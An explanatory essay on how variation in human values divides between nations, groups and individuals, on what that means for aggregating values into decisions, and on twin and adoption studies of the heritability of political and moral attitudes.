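# How Much Human Values Differ Between Individuals, Groups and the Species, and What This Means for Aggregating Them

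## What it means to divide variation in values between species, groups and individuals

Psychologists, political scientists and geneticists have spent decades measuring how much people differ in what they value between nations, between communities within a nation, and between neighbours. Some researchers measure values, which are general priorities such as security or fairness. Others measure attitudes, which are stances on an issue such as immigration, or moral judgements, which are verdicts on a particular case. The findings bear on the old ethical and political problem of how to turn many people's values into one decision, because some procedures give weight to nations or communities and others count only individuals.

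Suppose a survey asks four people whether divorce is ever justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). In Portugal, Inês answers 2 and Duarte 8. In Estonia, Kadri answers 4 and Jaan 10. In this invented example, each pair stands in for a whole country. The Portuguese average is 5 and the Estonian average is 7, so the averages differ by two points. Within each country, the two people differ by six points, and Duarte is more permissive than Kadri although his country is less permissive than hers. The disagreement is partly national and partly personal, and we can calculate the share of each. The calculation becomes more complicated if Inês answers 4 when the interviewer asks her again a month later, although nothing has happened to her or to Portugal.

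### The parts of an answer

A simple model makes room for all of this:

answer = human average + group departure + stable personal departure + noise on the occasion

The human average is the mean over everyone, here 6. The group departure is the country's average minus the human average, which is −1 for Portugal and +1 for Estonia. The stable personal departure is the average answer a person would give if asked many times, minus their country's average. If Inês would average 3, hers is −2, because Portugal's average is 5. The rest is noise from the particular occasion, such as a misread word, a bad morning or the influence of the previous question. Her first answer of 2 is then 6 − 1 − 2 − 1, where the final −1 is noise.

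The stable personal departure includes more than a person's convictions. Some people give high scores on every scale, and will do so again next month. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, a study of how people judge strangers, therefore treats a rater's general tendency towards high scores as ambiguous, because it may reflect an opinion or only a habit of using the scale.

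To compare the parts, statisticians use the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The four original answers lie 4, 2, 2 and 4 points from the mean of 6, so the squares are 16, 4, 4 and 16, and the variance is 10. The law of total variance splits that figure exactly in two:

total variance = variance of the group averages + average variance within groups

The group averages, 5 and 7, are each one point from the overall average of 6, so the between-group variance is 1. Within each country, both people are three points from their country's average, so the within-group variance is 9. The law is arithmetic, so it holds for any grouping, even an arbitrary one, whatever caused the differences. Applying it again within each country can separate lasting personal differences from noise, but only with at least two answers per person, because a survey that asks each person once gives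 only their combined variance.

### Two measures of the between-group share

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the between-group variance as a fraction of the total. The University of Zurich's *Multilevel modelling*, a teaching text, writes it with countries as the groups:

ICC = between-group variance / (between-group variance + within-group variance)

For the four respondents, that is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10, so 10% of the variation lies between the countries. This number is called a correlation because, in a large population, it equals the correlation between the answers of two people drawn at random from the same group.

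The ICC compares variances, which are squared standard deviations, and squaring exaggerates the gap between a large standard deviation and a small one. In a simulation in the University of Virginia Library's *Understanding ICC*, the group averages have a standard deviation of 1.8, and members of a group vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.2. The ratio is 9 to 1 in standard deviations but 81 to 1 in variances, so the ICC is 0.99. When groups differ less than the people within them, squaring makes the group differences look even smaller, so a small ICC can go with national differences that are easy to notice.

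Calculating an ICC requires answers that can be averaged, which many survey questions don't produce. For example, the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries, asks people to choose among political priorities: maintaining order, giving people more say, fighting rising prices and protecting freedom of speech. For such questions, *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* (Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, 2020) uses the cultural fixation index, or cultural FST, which is adapted from population genetics. The index treats survey questions like locations on the genome and answers like gene variants.

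The index compares pairs of people. Let H_T be the chance that two people from the pooled population give different answers, and H_G the chance that two people from the same group do. Then:

cultural FST = (H_T − H_G) / H_T

Suppose that in one country 40% of people put order first, 30% prices, 20% more say and 10% free speech. In a second country of equal size, 10% put order first and 40% free speech, and the shares for prices and more say are the same. Two people chosen at random from the same country have different priorities with probability 0.70. In the combined population, the shares are 25%, 30%, 20% and 25%, and the probability rises to 0.745. The index is the difference between the two probabilities divided by the combined one, or 0.045 / 0.745, which is about 0.06.

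On a yes/no question, this gives the same result as coding yes as 1 and no as 0 and applying the law of total variance. The two methods are so closely related that *An allele-sharing, moment-based estimator of global, population-specific and population-pair FST*, a population genetics paper, gives an intraclass correlation as one definition of the index. In Muthukrishna and colleagues' yes/no illustration, the index runs from 0, where half of each population says yes, through 0.11, to 1, where everyone in one population says yes and everyone in the other says no. The index is 0.11 when one third of one country and two thirds of another say yes. Doubling that gap, to one sixth and five sixths, quadruples the index to 0.44. Muthukrishna and colleagues accordingly warn that an index of 0.6 is not "twice" an index of 0.3.

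The ICC and the cultural FST give different results when countries have the same average answer but different distributions of answers. If everyone in one country answers 5, while in another half answer 1 and half answer 9, the averages match and the ICC is zero. Treating the answers as categories gives a cultural FST of 0.6. For this reason, Muthukrishna and colleagues object to comparing national averages. But when their measure is applied to categories, it ignores order, so two people who answer 5 and 6 count as differing as much as two who answer 1 and 10.

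### The 12/48/40 survey

Imagine now a survey of many countries in which answers to an attitude question have a total variance of 100 points, divided like this:

| Part of the answer | Points of variance | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 0 | The same for everyone |
| Group departure | 12 | Differences between country averages |
| Stable personal departure | 48 | Lasting differences between people in one country |
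| Noise on the occasion | 40 | Differences that a second interview would not reproduce |

The ICC by country is 0.12, so 12% of the variance in answers lies between countries and 88% within them. With a reliability of 0.60, 40 of those 88 points are measurement error, which would not recur if the same people answered again. Countries account for 12 of the remaining 60 points, so 20% of the disagreement lies between countries and 80% within them. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) removes measurement error from the within-country variance for this reason. It also removes the gaps between different survey programmes covering the same country, since those are not disagreements among citizens.

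Noise counts as variation within countries because it averages out in a national sample. With 1,000 respondents per country, personal differences and noise together add 88 / 1,000, less than a tenth of a point, to the variance of the country averages. An event that affects a whole country at once, such as a scandal in the week of the interviews, does not average out, and in a single survey its effect looks the same as a national difference.

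When 12% of the variance in answers lies between countries, the country averages have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, against 10 for the answers overall. Suppose one country's average is one of these 3.5-point standard deviations above the human average and another's is one below. If answers in both countries follow bell curves, a random person from the higher country will give a higher answer than a random person from the lower one about 70% of the time.

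### Three traps

**Variance shares cannot measure how much people's values have in common.** The average across all humans is a constant, so it contributes nothing to the variance. Adding three points to everyone's answer would leave every share unchanged. If everyone gave the same answer, total variance would be zero and there would be no shares to compute. *How Heritability Misleads about Race* (Block, 1996) uses the number of fingers as an example. Genes give nearly everyone five fingers on each hand, yet genetic differences explain very little of the variation in finger number, because most of that variation comes from accidents and problems in fetal development.

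The same goes for values. Suppose answers about divorce have a variance of 8, while nearly everyone answers 1 on cruelty to children and the variance is 0.2. Both questions could have the same 12/48/40 split, even though the variance is forty times as large for divorce. A low between-country share means that the countries' answers overlap, but their citizens may still disagree about nearly everything.

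Differences between people don't show what they have in common, so researchers can ask many people to rate many things and measure how much the ratings vary from one thing to the next. In *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, agreement among listeners appears as variance between voices, because nearly everyone finds some voices more attractive than others. Private taste appears as variance in how particular listeners respond to particular voices. The same design would work if people rated murder, queue-jumping and white lies instead of voices. Measuring a "species share" in the strict sense would require a second species in the sample.

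**Stable differences between individuals are not necessarily genetic.** The 48 points of stable personal difference combine the effects of upbringing, religion, work, friends and illness with any effect of genes, and the genetic contribution could be anywhere from 0 to 48 points. Estimating heritability, the share of variance within one population at one time that is statistically associated with genetic differences, requires other study designs, chiefly comparisons of twins. Even high heritability would not show that genes code for the trait. Block observes that when only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable because it was associated with the chromosomal difference between women and men. Its heritability fell when men began wearing them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* entry reports the geneticist Richard Lewontin's general objection that dividing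 the observed variation into genetic and environmental portions does not separate genetic from environmental causes in development.

We also can't infer the source of differences between groups from the source of differences within them. In Lewontin's example, which Block retells, two handfuls of ordinary seed corn are taken from the same bag, and one is grown in a uniform, nutrient-rich solution and the other in a uniform, nutrient-poor one. All the variation in height within each handful comes from genes, but the difference in average height between the handfuls comes from the difference in nutrients.

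The 12/48/40 split describes variation across a population, so it can't be used to divide up one person's values. Block quotes Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book on intelligence, wrongly explaining a heritability of 60% as "60 percent of the IQ in any given person". It would be the same mistake to tell Inês that 12% of her opinion of divorce comes from being Portuguese.

**A share of variance depends on the sample.** It is a fraction of the total, so it changes when either the part or the total changes. If the 12/48/40 survey covered only university students, personal differences might shrink from 48 points to 20. The country share would then rise to 17%, even if the differences between countries stayed the same. If the survey instead covered only a few similar neighbouring countries, whose averages contributed just 2 points of variance, the share would drop to about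 2%. Averaging four interviews per person would cut the noise from 40 points to 10 and raise the country share to 17%, although the people and their views would be the same. Block gives an extreme example for heritability, a million clones of the politician Newt Gingrich brought up in very different surroundings. Heritability among them would be zero because they have no genetic differences. *Diversity and its causes*, a paper on Lewontin's thought, attributes to him the general principle that a split of variance depends on the mix of genotypes and environments in the sampled population.

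The choice of questions and the coding of answers also matter. Muthukrishna and colleagues merge "very important" with "rather important" because societies differ in how readily people choose extreme answers. This removes that bias, but also any real difference of degree between the two answers.

The between-group share of variation depends on how the groups are chosen. Dividing countries into regions can raise the share but never lower it, and if every respondent were treated as a group, it would reach 100%. Weights have an equally large effect. Suppose the average score is 4 in one country and 8 in another, with a variance of 9 within each. If the countries have equal weight, the difference between them makes up 31% of the total variance. If the first country has 99 times as many people and every person counts once, it makes up less than 2%. Lewontin faced these choices when he divided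 human genetic diversity between and within populations. *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity* describes how he decided which peoples to include and how to sort them, and how he gave them equal weight because he reasoned that this would favour finding differences between groups.

### From shares to decisions

An aggregation rule turns many people's values into one ranking, choice or policy. For votes, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry defines it as a function that assigns a decision to each combination of individual votes. An anonymous rule, such as simple majority, gives the same result if people swap votes, so group membership cannot affect the result. A group-based rule gives weights, vetoes or guarantees to groups, so its result depends on how people are divided into groups.

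Nine people, three in each of three countries, vote on a proposal. Two people in country A, one in B and one in C support it. It fails by five votes to four under majority rule, and by two to one under a rule that gives each country one vote. If the supporter in C swaps places with an opponent in B, most people in B support the proposal. It then passes by two to one under the country rule but still fails by five to four under majority rule. The swap changes nobody's opinion, but it raises the between-country share of variance from 0.10 to 0.40.

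The shares might therefore matter to the choice of rule. If every country held the same mix of opinion, a vote by countries and a vote by persons would give the same result. When opinion differs between countries, the two results can diverge, but the divergence doesn't simply grow with the between-country share. If three countries of equal population were each unanimous, that share would be 1 and the two rules would agree again.

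The shares can also matter before anyone applies a rule. Nobody can interview all of humanity, so applying a rule on a large scale requires estimating most people's values. The 12/48/40 split determines how much knowing where a person lives improves the estimate of their values.

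## Twin studies of political and moral attitudes

The 12/48/40 survey did not show how much of its 48 points of stable personal difference is genetic. For about fifty years, researchers have tried to answer such questions by comparing identical and fraternal twins. Identical twins have virtually the same genes, while fraternal twins, like ordinary siblings, share about half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in their politics than fraternal twins are, their greater genetic similarity is one possible reason.

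### From two correlations to three shares

Researchers give identical and fraternal twins the same questionnaire and calculate a correlation for each kind. This is the same intraclass correlation used for countries, applied to pairs of twins, so a correlation of 0.62 means that 62% of the variance lies between pairs and 38% within them.

The classical twin design divides the variance into three parts. A is additive genetic effects, and its share of the variance is the heritability. C is the common or shared environment, the influences that make siblings alike, such as their parents' religion or the neighbourhood they grew up in. E is the non-shared environment, which is everything else that makes siblings differ, including separate friends, different jobs and measurement error.

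Identical twins who grow up together share all of A and all of C. Their correlation, rMZ (for "monozygotic", the technical name), is therefore:

rMZ = A + C

Fraternal ("dizygotic") twins share all of C but only half of A:

rDZ = A/2 + C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half of A. Doubling the difference gives A itself, and the other two shares follow:

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = 2rDZ − rMZ

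E = 1 − rMZ

Suppose identical twins correlate at 0.62 on a scale of conservatism and fraternal twins at 0.42. A is twice the difference, or 40%. C is twice the fraternal correlation minus the identical one (0.84 − 0.62), or 22%, and E is the remaining 38%. *The Etiology of Science Performance*, a twin study of schoolchildren, illustrates the same arithmetic with correlations of 0.80 and 0.50, which give a heritability of 60% and 20% for each kind of environment.

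Doubling the difference also doubles any chance error in it. With 500 pairs of each kind and correlations of 0.62 and 0.42, the margin of error on A is about 18 percentage points, so the heritability could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 58%. Reliable estimates need thousands of pairs.

Most researchers now fit a statistical model to the data instead of subtracting one correlation from the other. The reasoning is the same, but they can also drop A (genetic influence) or C (shared environment) and check whether the model fits noticeably worse. If a model without A fits about as well, they report no clear evidence of heritability. In a small sample, this can happen even when genes matter.

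### How the estimates go wrong

The formulas depend on three assumptions. The first is that identical and fraternal twins experience equally similar environments, at least in the respects that affect the attitude. The second is that their parents paired up at random with respect to the attitude. The third is that genetic effects add up, so that each gene variant has the same effect whatever other variants a person carries. The table shows how the same two correlations, 0.62 and 0.42, could arise from different true shares if one of these assumptions failed.

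| Situation | Genetic | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| More similar treatment adds 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation | 30% | 27% | 43% |
| Fraternal twins share 60% of genetic effects, because like marries like | 50% | 12% | 38% |
| A tenth of the variance comes from interaction between the two copies of a gene | 35% | 27% | 38% |

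**Equal environments.** People may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, and identical twins may spend more time together. If this makes their attitudes more similar, the formulas count the extra similarity as genetic. In the second row of the table, similar treatment adds 5 points to the correlation for identical twins but 10 points to the heritability estimate, because the formula doubles the difference between the identical and fraternal correlations.

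Twins can also influence each other directly. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026), in *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, studied the earnings of American twins, including the part of a person's pay that depends on which firm employs them. Standard methods showed substantial heritability for this part, but the estimate was much lower when they left out pairs who worked at the same firm. One twin may well have helped the other get the job. Political opinions could pass between twins in a similar way. This influence inflates A if it is stronger between identical twins than between fraternal twins, and inflates C if it is equally strong in both.

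**Random mating.** Couples tend to agree about politics. A meta-analysis cited in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) found a correlation of 0.58 between partners' political values. When conservatives marry conservatives, the parents tend to carry similar versions of whatever genes influence conservatism, so their fraternal twins share more than half of the genetic effects. Identical twins already share all of them, so only the fraternal correlation rises. The formulas count this rise as shared environment, which makes C too high and heritability too low. *Conventional twin studies overestimate the environmental differences between families*, a German study of educational attainment, found signs of a substantial error in this direction when it compared an analysis of twins alone with one that included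 their relatives.

**Additive effects.** Some genetic effects depend on combinations of variants. Identical twins share all of these effects, but fraternal twins share only about a quarter of those from interactions between the two copies of one gene, and almost none of those from combinations across many genes. This widens the gap between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations more than the formulas allow for, so the estimate of heritability is too high and the estimate of C is too low.

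Two of these failures push the heritability estimate up and one pushes it down, and the two correlations alone can't show which effect is larger. Researchers can partly solve this by including the twins' parents and other siblings. Kornadt, Hufer and colleagues (2018), in *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation*, explain that data on these relatives let researchers estimate how alike the parents are, what parents pass on other than genes, and whether twins share influences that other siblings don't.

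Errors in classifying twins as identical or fraternal have a more predictable effect. Many studies rely on questions about how alike the twins look, which Kandler and colleagues say classify 92% to 97% of pairs correctly. Each misclassified pair brings the correlations for the two types of twins closer together, which lowers the estimate of heritability.

Even when all the assumptions hold, a genetic share can include effects of the environment. Kandler and colleagues describe how young conservatives may choose news sources and friends that affirm their leanings. If genes contributed to those leanings, identical twins will tend to make similar choices, and the formulas assign the effects of those choices to A. Parents also give their children both genes and a home that reflects the parents' own genes. Both kinds of twins receive both, so the classical formulas assign this overlap, known as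 passive gene–environment correlation, to C.

### Noise and national culture

Suppose Inês, from the divorce survey, has an identical twin called Leonor, and both would average 3 if an interviewer asked them many times. On the day of the study, Inês misreads a word and answers 2, while Leonor is in a generous mood and answers 4. The two-point difference counts towards E, just as it would if it came from only one sister having gone through a divorce. A survey that asks each person only once, as this study does, can't separate such chance variation in answers from the effects of different experiences.

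In the 12/48/40 survey, 40 of the 88 points of variance within countries were noise. Suppose that in every country identical twins correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins at 0.30. The formulas then assign 30% of the variance within countries to A (genes), 15% to C (the shared environment) and 55% to E, or about 26, 13 and 48 points. But 40 of the 48 points in E are noise, which leaves only about 8 for friends, jobs, illnesses and everything else that makes two siblings lastingly different. Without the noise, the heritability would be 55% instead of 30%.

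A longer questionnaire reduces this problem, because a slip on one question matters less when there are fifty. But a bad day can affect all fifty answers, and only repeated interviews can show how large that effect is.

The other 12 points in the survey, the differences between countries, don't appear in the twin results. Everyone in Portugal lives under the same divorce law and has the same national history. If these lower every Portuguese answer by the same amount, the correlations between twins don't change. A, C and E add up to 100% of the variance within the country, so no share is left for the influence of the country itself.

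C therefore measures only how much differences between families in one country contribute to differences in their children's attitudes, not the overall influence of culture. If a government closed all religious and private schools and gave every child the same moral education, schools might influence attitudes more than ever, but C would probably fall because families would differ less in the schooling their children received. Genes would then account for a larger share of the remaining variation.

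Researchers could include national differences by pooling twins from many countries in one sample. In the 12/48/40 survey, all 12 points would then count toward C, because both twins in a pair come from the same country, and C would rise from 15% to 25%. But researchers usually estimate the shares separately within each national sample.

### Conservatism

Much of the evidence on political attitudes comes from versions of a conservatism scale by the psychologists Wilson and Patterson. People answer "yes", "no" or "?" to catch-phrases such as "death penalty", "school prayer" and "living together". The score adds up attitudes to many issues, which makes it fairly reliable. Schwabe, Jonker and van den Berg (2015), in *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*, report a reliability of 0.94 for the original 50 items and 0.81 for a version with 27. They also criticise the usual scoring for placing "?" halfway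 between "yes" and "no", since some people may choose it because they don't understand the phrase or don't care.

The best-known early study appeared in 1986, with the Australian geneticist Nick Martin as lead author. It covered more than 4,500 pairs of twins, according to Pincock in *Are politics in your DNA?*. The Australian twins in the study answered a fifty-item questionnaire, and Martin and colleagues added data on spouses' attitudes, according to *Missing compared to what?*, a review of research on heritability and culture. These data mattered because similarity between spouses can make genetic inheritance look like the influence of a shared home. Martin and colleagues concluded that the results pointed to genetic factors more than cultural ones.

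Schwabe and colleagues report correlations of 0.60 for men and 0.64 for women among Martin's identical twins. By the formula for E, personal experience and noise together account for 40% of the variance among men and 36% among women. So even people with the same genes and the same childhood home were far from agreeing on every item on the list.

The influence of genes and environment on political attitudes seems to vary considerably with age. Lyndon Eaves and colleagues studied conservatism in twins aged 9 to 75. In that study, according to Kornadt and colleagues, the shared environment accounted for much of the variance before age 20, while genetic effects were most important in adulthood. Similarly, a 2009 study by the political scientist Peter Hatemi and colleagues found that genetic influences were negligible at about age 10 and became substantial at about 21, while environmental influences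 peaked at about 17.

The usual explanation is that teenage twins hear the same opinions at home, whereas adults choose their own company. If genes influence that choice, they will explain more of the variance once people leave home. Kornadt and colleagues found partial support for this in a study of political behaviour rather than attitudes. They compared 2,042 complete pairs of German twins, aged about 17 or 23, on political participation, political interest and membership of clubs and other groups. Genetic effects were mostly larger in the older group, and the environment that twins share had significant effects only in the younger one. But at both ages, the main source of differences was individual experience, combined with measurement error.

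Heritability also varies between the sexes. Using data on about 30,000 twins and relatives in Virginia, Eaves and colleagues estimated the heritability of conservatism at 65% for men and 45% for women. Neither figure can be the heritability of conservatism in general, since the estimates differ by 20 points even within one American state.

Thomas Bouchard and colleagues studied twins who had grown up apart. Identical twins raised in separate homes share their genes but not their upbringing, so their correlation directly estimates heritability. This works only if the two homes are no more alike than any two homes picked at random. If adoption agencies placed both twins with similar families, or if the twins met and compared opinions before the study, the estimate will be too high. Bouchard and colleagues reported a heritability of 56% on a 28-item version of the conservatism scale, within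 the range found in studies of twins who grew up together.

For the broadest estimate, published in 2014, Hatemi and colleagues combined nine studies totaling more than 12,000 twin pairs. The studies spanned four decades and, as ScienceNordic reported, five countries (Australia, Hungary, Denmark, Sweden and the United States). On average across 19 measures of political ideology, genes accounted for 40% of the variation, the shared environment for 18% and the non-shared environment for 42%. These shares correspond to correlations of about 0.58 for identical twins and 0.38 for fraternal twins.

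With so many pairs, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between the two kinds of twins. But a large sample doesn't correct for unequal environments or for couples' similarity, because those errors affect every study in the same direction. The average also covers different kinds of opinion. Among American twins, genetic differences play a more modest role in which party people identify with than in their attitudes and ideology. The 40/18/42 split describes differences between people within the five countries, so it would be the same however much Hungarians and Swedes disagreed on average. Whether the split would hold in less similar societies and whether researchers can find the genes responsible are separate questions.

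### Authoritarianism and social dominance

Kandler and colleagues tested the ideas about age and family more directly in 1,440 German families with twins. They measured two broad political orientations. Right-wing authoritarianism combines a preference for collective security and established conventions with resistance to social change. Social dominance orientation is a preference for group hierarchies that favour one's own group. People who score high on one tend to score high on the other, and the two correlated at 0.42 in this sample.

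Earlier twin studies had put the genetic share of variation in authoritarianism at 30% to 50% and the shared environment's at 10% to 30%. For social dominance, the averages were about 30% and 10%. But a German study by Kandler, Bell and Riemann (2016) shows that the classical formulas can give odd results. It combined people's own answers with reports by others who knew them to remove measurement error. On social dominance, identical twins then correlated at 0.66 and fraternal twins at 0.62. By the classical formulas, genes would account for 8% of the variance and the shared environment for 58%. But the twins' parents correlated with each other at 0.42, so part of the fraternal twins' similarity may have come from having genetically similar parents. Taking this into account reduced the estimates for the shared environment. The remaining effect came mainly from influences within the twins'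 own generation, such as shared friends, rather than from their parents.

In the 2025 study, Kandler and colleagues added non-twin siblings to test whether brothers and sisters of different ages also share these influences. The 5,089 participants included twins, siblings and parents. The twins were in three age groups, averaging 15, 21 and 27. Everyone rated four statements about authoritarianism and four about social dominance. One of the authoritarianism statements was that obedience, discipline and virtue are the keys to a good life.

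The total genetic share was similar for the two orientations, but the environmental influences differed. Parents influenced their children's authoritarianism in ways that didn't depend on genes, and the overlap between parents' genes and the home they provided accounted for 17% of the variance. Both effects were negligible for social dominance. Experiences particular to one person accounted for 37% of the variance in social dominance but only 14% in authoritarianism. Kandler and colleagues suggest that authoritarian values concern order and cohesion, which families have to settle among themselves and often express through religion, while attitudes to hierarchies between groups matter more outside the home. This explanation fits the results, but the study didn't test it.

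The figures of 37% and 14% exclude measurement error, which Kandler and colleagues estimated from how well a person's answers to the four statements agreed. The correction was large because the raw scores had a reliability of only about 0.60 for authoritarianism and 0.54 for social dominance. It can't have removed all temporary influences, because the families answered these questions in only one round of interviews. A passing mood that affected all four answers would still look like a lasting trait.

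Twins also shared influences that their other siblings did not. They are the same age, often have the same friends, and may change each other's minds. The classical design includes these influences in C, which seriously complicates using C to estimate how much ordinary brothers and sisters get from a common home.

Kandler and colleagues had predicted that the genetic share would grow with age and that the overlap between parents' genes and the home would shrink, but they found no significant change in either. For authoritarianism, the influences that only twins share grew from negligible at 15 to substantial in the adult groups, perhaps because twins begin to talk about politics around the age when they can vote.

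The study weakens the claim that family influence fades after adolescence while genetic influence grows, but it doesn't refute the earlier findings on age. Dividing the families into three groups limited statistical power, and the genetic share of variation in social dominance rose with age, though not significantly. The groups were also born in different years, so growing up in different periods might explain any difference between them or hide an effect of age.

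### The dispute over moral foundations

Moral foundations theory holds that people's moral judgements draw on a few intuitive concerns: avoiding harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and sanctity. Psychologists developed it to explain differences between cultures and later used it to explain why people within one country are liberal or conservative. If the foundations are innate predispositions that shape political views, they should be stable over a person's life and at least partly heritable.

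Smith, Alford and colleagues (2017), in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, tested this with Australian twins questioned in about 2008 and again in about 2010. They found little evidence that the foundations were heritable, and people's scores changed considerably between the two rounds. Smith's co-authors included Martin and Hatemi, who were unlikely to dismiss genetic explanations because both had reported substantial heritability for political attitudes.

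The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, in *Are moral foundations heritable?*, objected that the first round of the twin study had barely measured the foundations. It had two questions for each foundation, while the standard questionnaire has six and Haidt and colleagues regard four as the minimum. Haidt's group had also dropped three of the ten questions from its own questionnaire because they worked badly. The study's measure of political ideology, by contrast, had 23 items.

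Haidt checked how much the number of questions mattered, using the answers of 28,596 people who had completed a longer version of the questionnaire. Reliability, meaning how closely answers to questions on the same foundation agree, averaged 0.74 with six questions per foundation, 0.71 with four and 0.53 with the two that Smith and colleagues had used. The average correlation with political ideology fell from 0.45 with six questions to 0.40 with four and 0.29 with two.

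Smith and colleagues had defended the short version by showing that its two-question scores correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with scores from four questions. But those four included the same two, and that overlap alone can produce a high correlation. When Haidt filled four columns with random digits, the average of the first two correlated at 0.74 with the average of all four.

Low reliability shrinks the correlations for both kinds of twins, and the estimate of heritability shrinks in proportion. If the true heritability of a foundation were 40%, a scale with a reliability of 0.74 would show about 30%, and one with a reliability of 0.53 about 21%. A study with a moderate sample might not be able to distinguish 21% from zero. Haidt's objection therefore explains how the first round could have missed a real genetic influence. The objection is even stronger against the finding that the foundations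 are unstable, because a person's scores may differ between a poor measurement and a better one even if the person hasn't changed.

The objection has less force for the second round, which used the version with four questions per foundation. In *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, Smith and Hatemi (2020) reanalysed both rounds in ways meant to raise the heritability estimate. They ignored the division into five foundations and removed every question on which fraternal twins were at least as similar as identical twins. Heritability was still only 12% to 14% for the ten questions in the first round and 23% to 24% for the twenty in the second. Models with no genetic influence fitted the answers just as well. The estimate was higher with the better questionnaire, which is consistent with Haidt's argument, but well below the 40% average for political attitudes.

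Zakharin and Bates (2022) then ran two new twin studies with 2,020 participants in total. In their model, genes and environment act on an underlying factor, which influences answers to several sets of questions. The factor contains only what the sets have in common, so it excludes most of the noise in any one of them. This partly answers Haidt's objection to short scales. In the first study, they found significant heritability for two broad factors, the "individualising" concern with harm and fairness and the "binding" concern with loyalty, authority and sanctity.

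The evidence that moral concerns are heritable is better at this broad level than for the separate foundations in the Australian data. But a broad factor can also reflect how people tend to answer questionnaires. Haidt himself noticed that some people give everything a high rating when asked how relevant various considerations are to their moral decisions. If that habit is partly heritable, it could contribute to the factor's heritability even if genes had no influence on morality. The dispute is also more about how to measure moral concerns than about how twins behave, so larger samples with the same questions would not settle it.

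### Dilemmas, utilitarian leanings and values

Other researchers ask people to judge particular cases rather than abstract principles. In a typical sacrificial dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone causes the death of one other person. Smith and Hatemi gave such dilemmas to twins and found consistent, significant evidence that their answers were heritable. Together with their results on moral foundations, this suggests that whether morality appears heritable depends partly on which moral questions researchers ask.

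Answers to the dilemmas are harder to interpret. Being willing to sacrifice one person for five fits utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total well-being they produce, but Smith and Hatemi cite work by the philosopher Guy Kahane and colleagues, who found little relationship between answers to such dilemmas and other utilitarian beliefs. For example, someone may approve of pushing a stranger off a bridge to save five others without feeling any obligation to help strangers abroad.

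The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures two leanings separately. "Impartial beneficence" is a commitment to promoting everyone's well-being without favouring one's own family or group, and "instrumental harm" is a willingness to harm some people for a greater good. Timothy Bates, who co-authored the second moral foundations study, analysed the answers of 439 identical and 627 fraternal twins from the Brisbane Adolescent Twin Study. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* reports heritability of 58% for impartial beneficence and 42% for instrumental harm.

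These figures are as high as those for political attitudes, but they come from a much smaller sample than the pooled political one. With about 220 identical and 310 fraternal pairs, the classical formulas would give each estimate a margin of error of more than 25 percentage points. Assuming that the shared environment has no effect narrows the margins, but the narrower margins are valid only if that assumption is correct. The study is better evidence that both leanings are partly heritable than that one is more heritable than the other.

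Researchers have also studied values, as distinct from attitudes and moral judgements. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of twin studies of values, found that the environment family members share generally had weaker effects, while the non-shared environment contributed to every value. The review discusses the apparent conflict between this finding and the common belief that children learn their values at home.

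The method partly explains why C is small. A parent who preaches ambition may inspire one twin and repel the other, and that influence counts toward E because it makes the twins differ. If nearly all parents in a country teach their children not to steal, the lesson may be one of the strongest influences on the children's values, but it adds nothing to C because it creates no differences between families. A small C means that, genes aside, knowing which family someone grew up in would do little to predict how that person differs from the rest of the country.

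## Adoption, DNA and cross-society checks on the twin estimates

Twin researchers infer the influence of a home from how alike siblings turn out. Adoption allows a more direct comparison, because adopted children get their genes from one pair of parents and their upbringing from another. Shared genes can't explain why they resemble the parents who raised them, and upbringing can't explain why they resemble birth parents they never knew.

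### Two sets of parents

Sweden's registers allow this comparison for running for office. In *It Runs in the Family*, Oskarsson, Dawes and Lindgren (2017) linked people born between 1960 and 1980 to their parents and to the candidate lists for ten elections from 1982 to 2014. Most of the candidates were running for municipal councils. The data covered 10,141 adoptees and almost two million people raised by their birth parents. Running for office is a behaviour, not a value or an attitude, but the registers record it for both sets of parents without questionnaires.

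For people raised by their birth parents, a single number, β, measures how much more likely the children of candidates are to run:

chance of running = baseline + β × (a parent ran)

For adoptees, there are two numbers:

chance of running = baseline + α₁ × (a birth parent ran) + α₂ × (an adoptive parent ran)

Here α₁ covers influences before birth (genes and conditions in the womb), and α₂ covers everything after birth. If adoptees and their families are otherwise like everyone else, α₁ and α₂ should add up to β.

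Among people raised by their birth parents, 2.3% ran at least once, and having a parent who ran raised the chance by 5.4 percentage points. Among adoptees, the increase was 3.5 points for a birth parent who ran and 3.4 points for an adoptive parent. The two increases add up to 6.9 points, and chance could explain the difference from 5.4. The even split between birth and adoptive parents is also approximate, because only 338 adoptees ever ran. This makes the margins of error about 2.5 points for birth parents and 1.8 for adoptive parents.

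The method fails if officials placed children with families like their birth families, if the months before placement had lasting effects, or if adoptees knew about their birth parents' politics. Some matching probably occurred in Sweden, but the results were the same when Oskarsson and colleagues kept only adoptees whose birth and adoptive parents lived in different counties. Most of the children joined their adoptive families when they were between 3 and 12 months old, and few later asked for their records.

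They also tried to find out what parents pass on. Controlling for sons' cognitive ability and aptitude for service, as measured by military conscription tests, did not reduce the link with birth parents at all. Controlling for education barely changed the link with adoptive parents, which suggests that the parents' own political activity matters. The largest post-birth estimate was 6.4 points, for adoptive mothers and their daughters. That would make sense if daughters treat their mothers as role models, but the sample was too small to show that this pair differs from the others.

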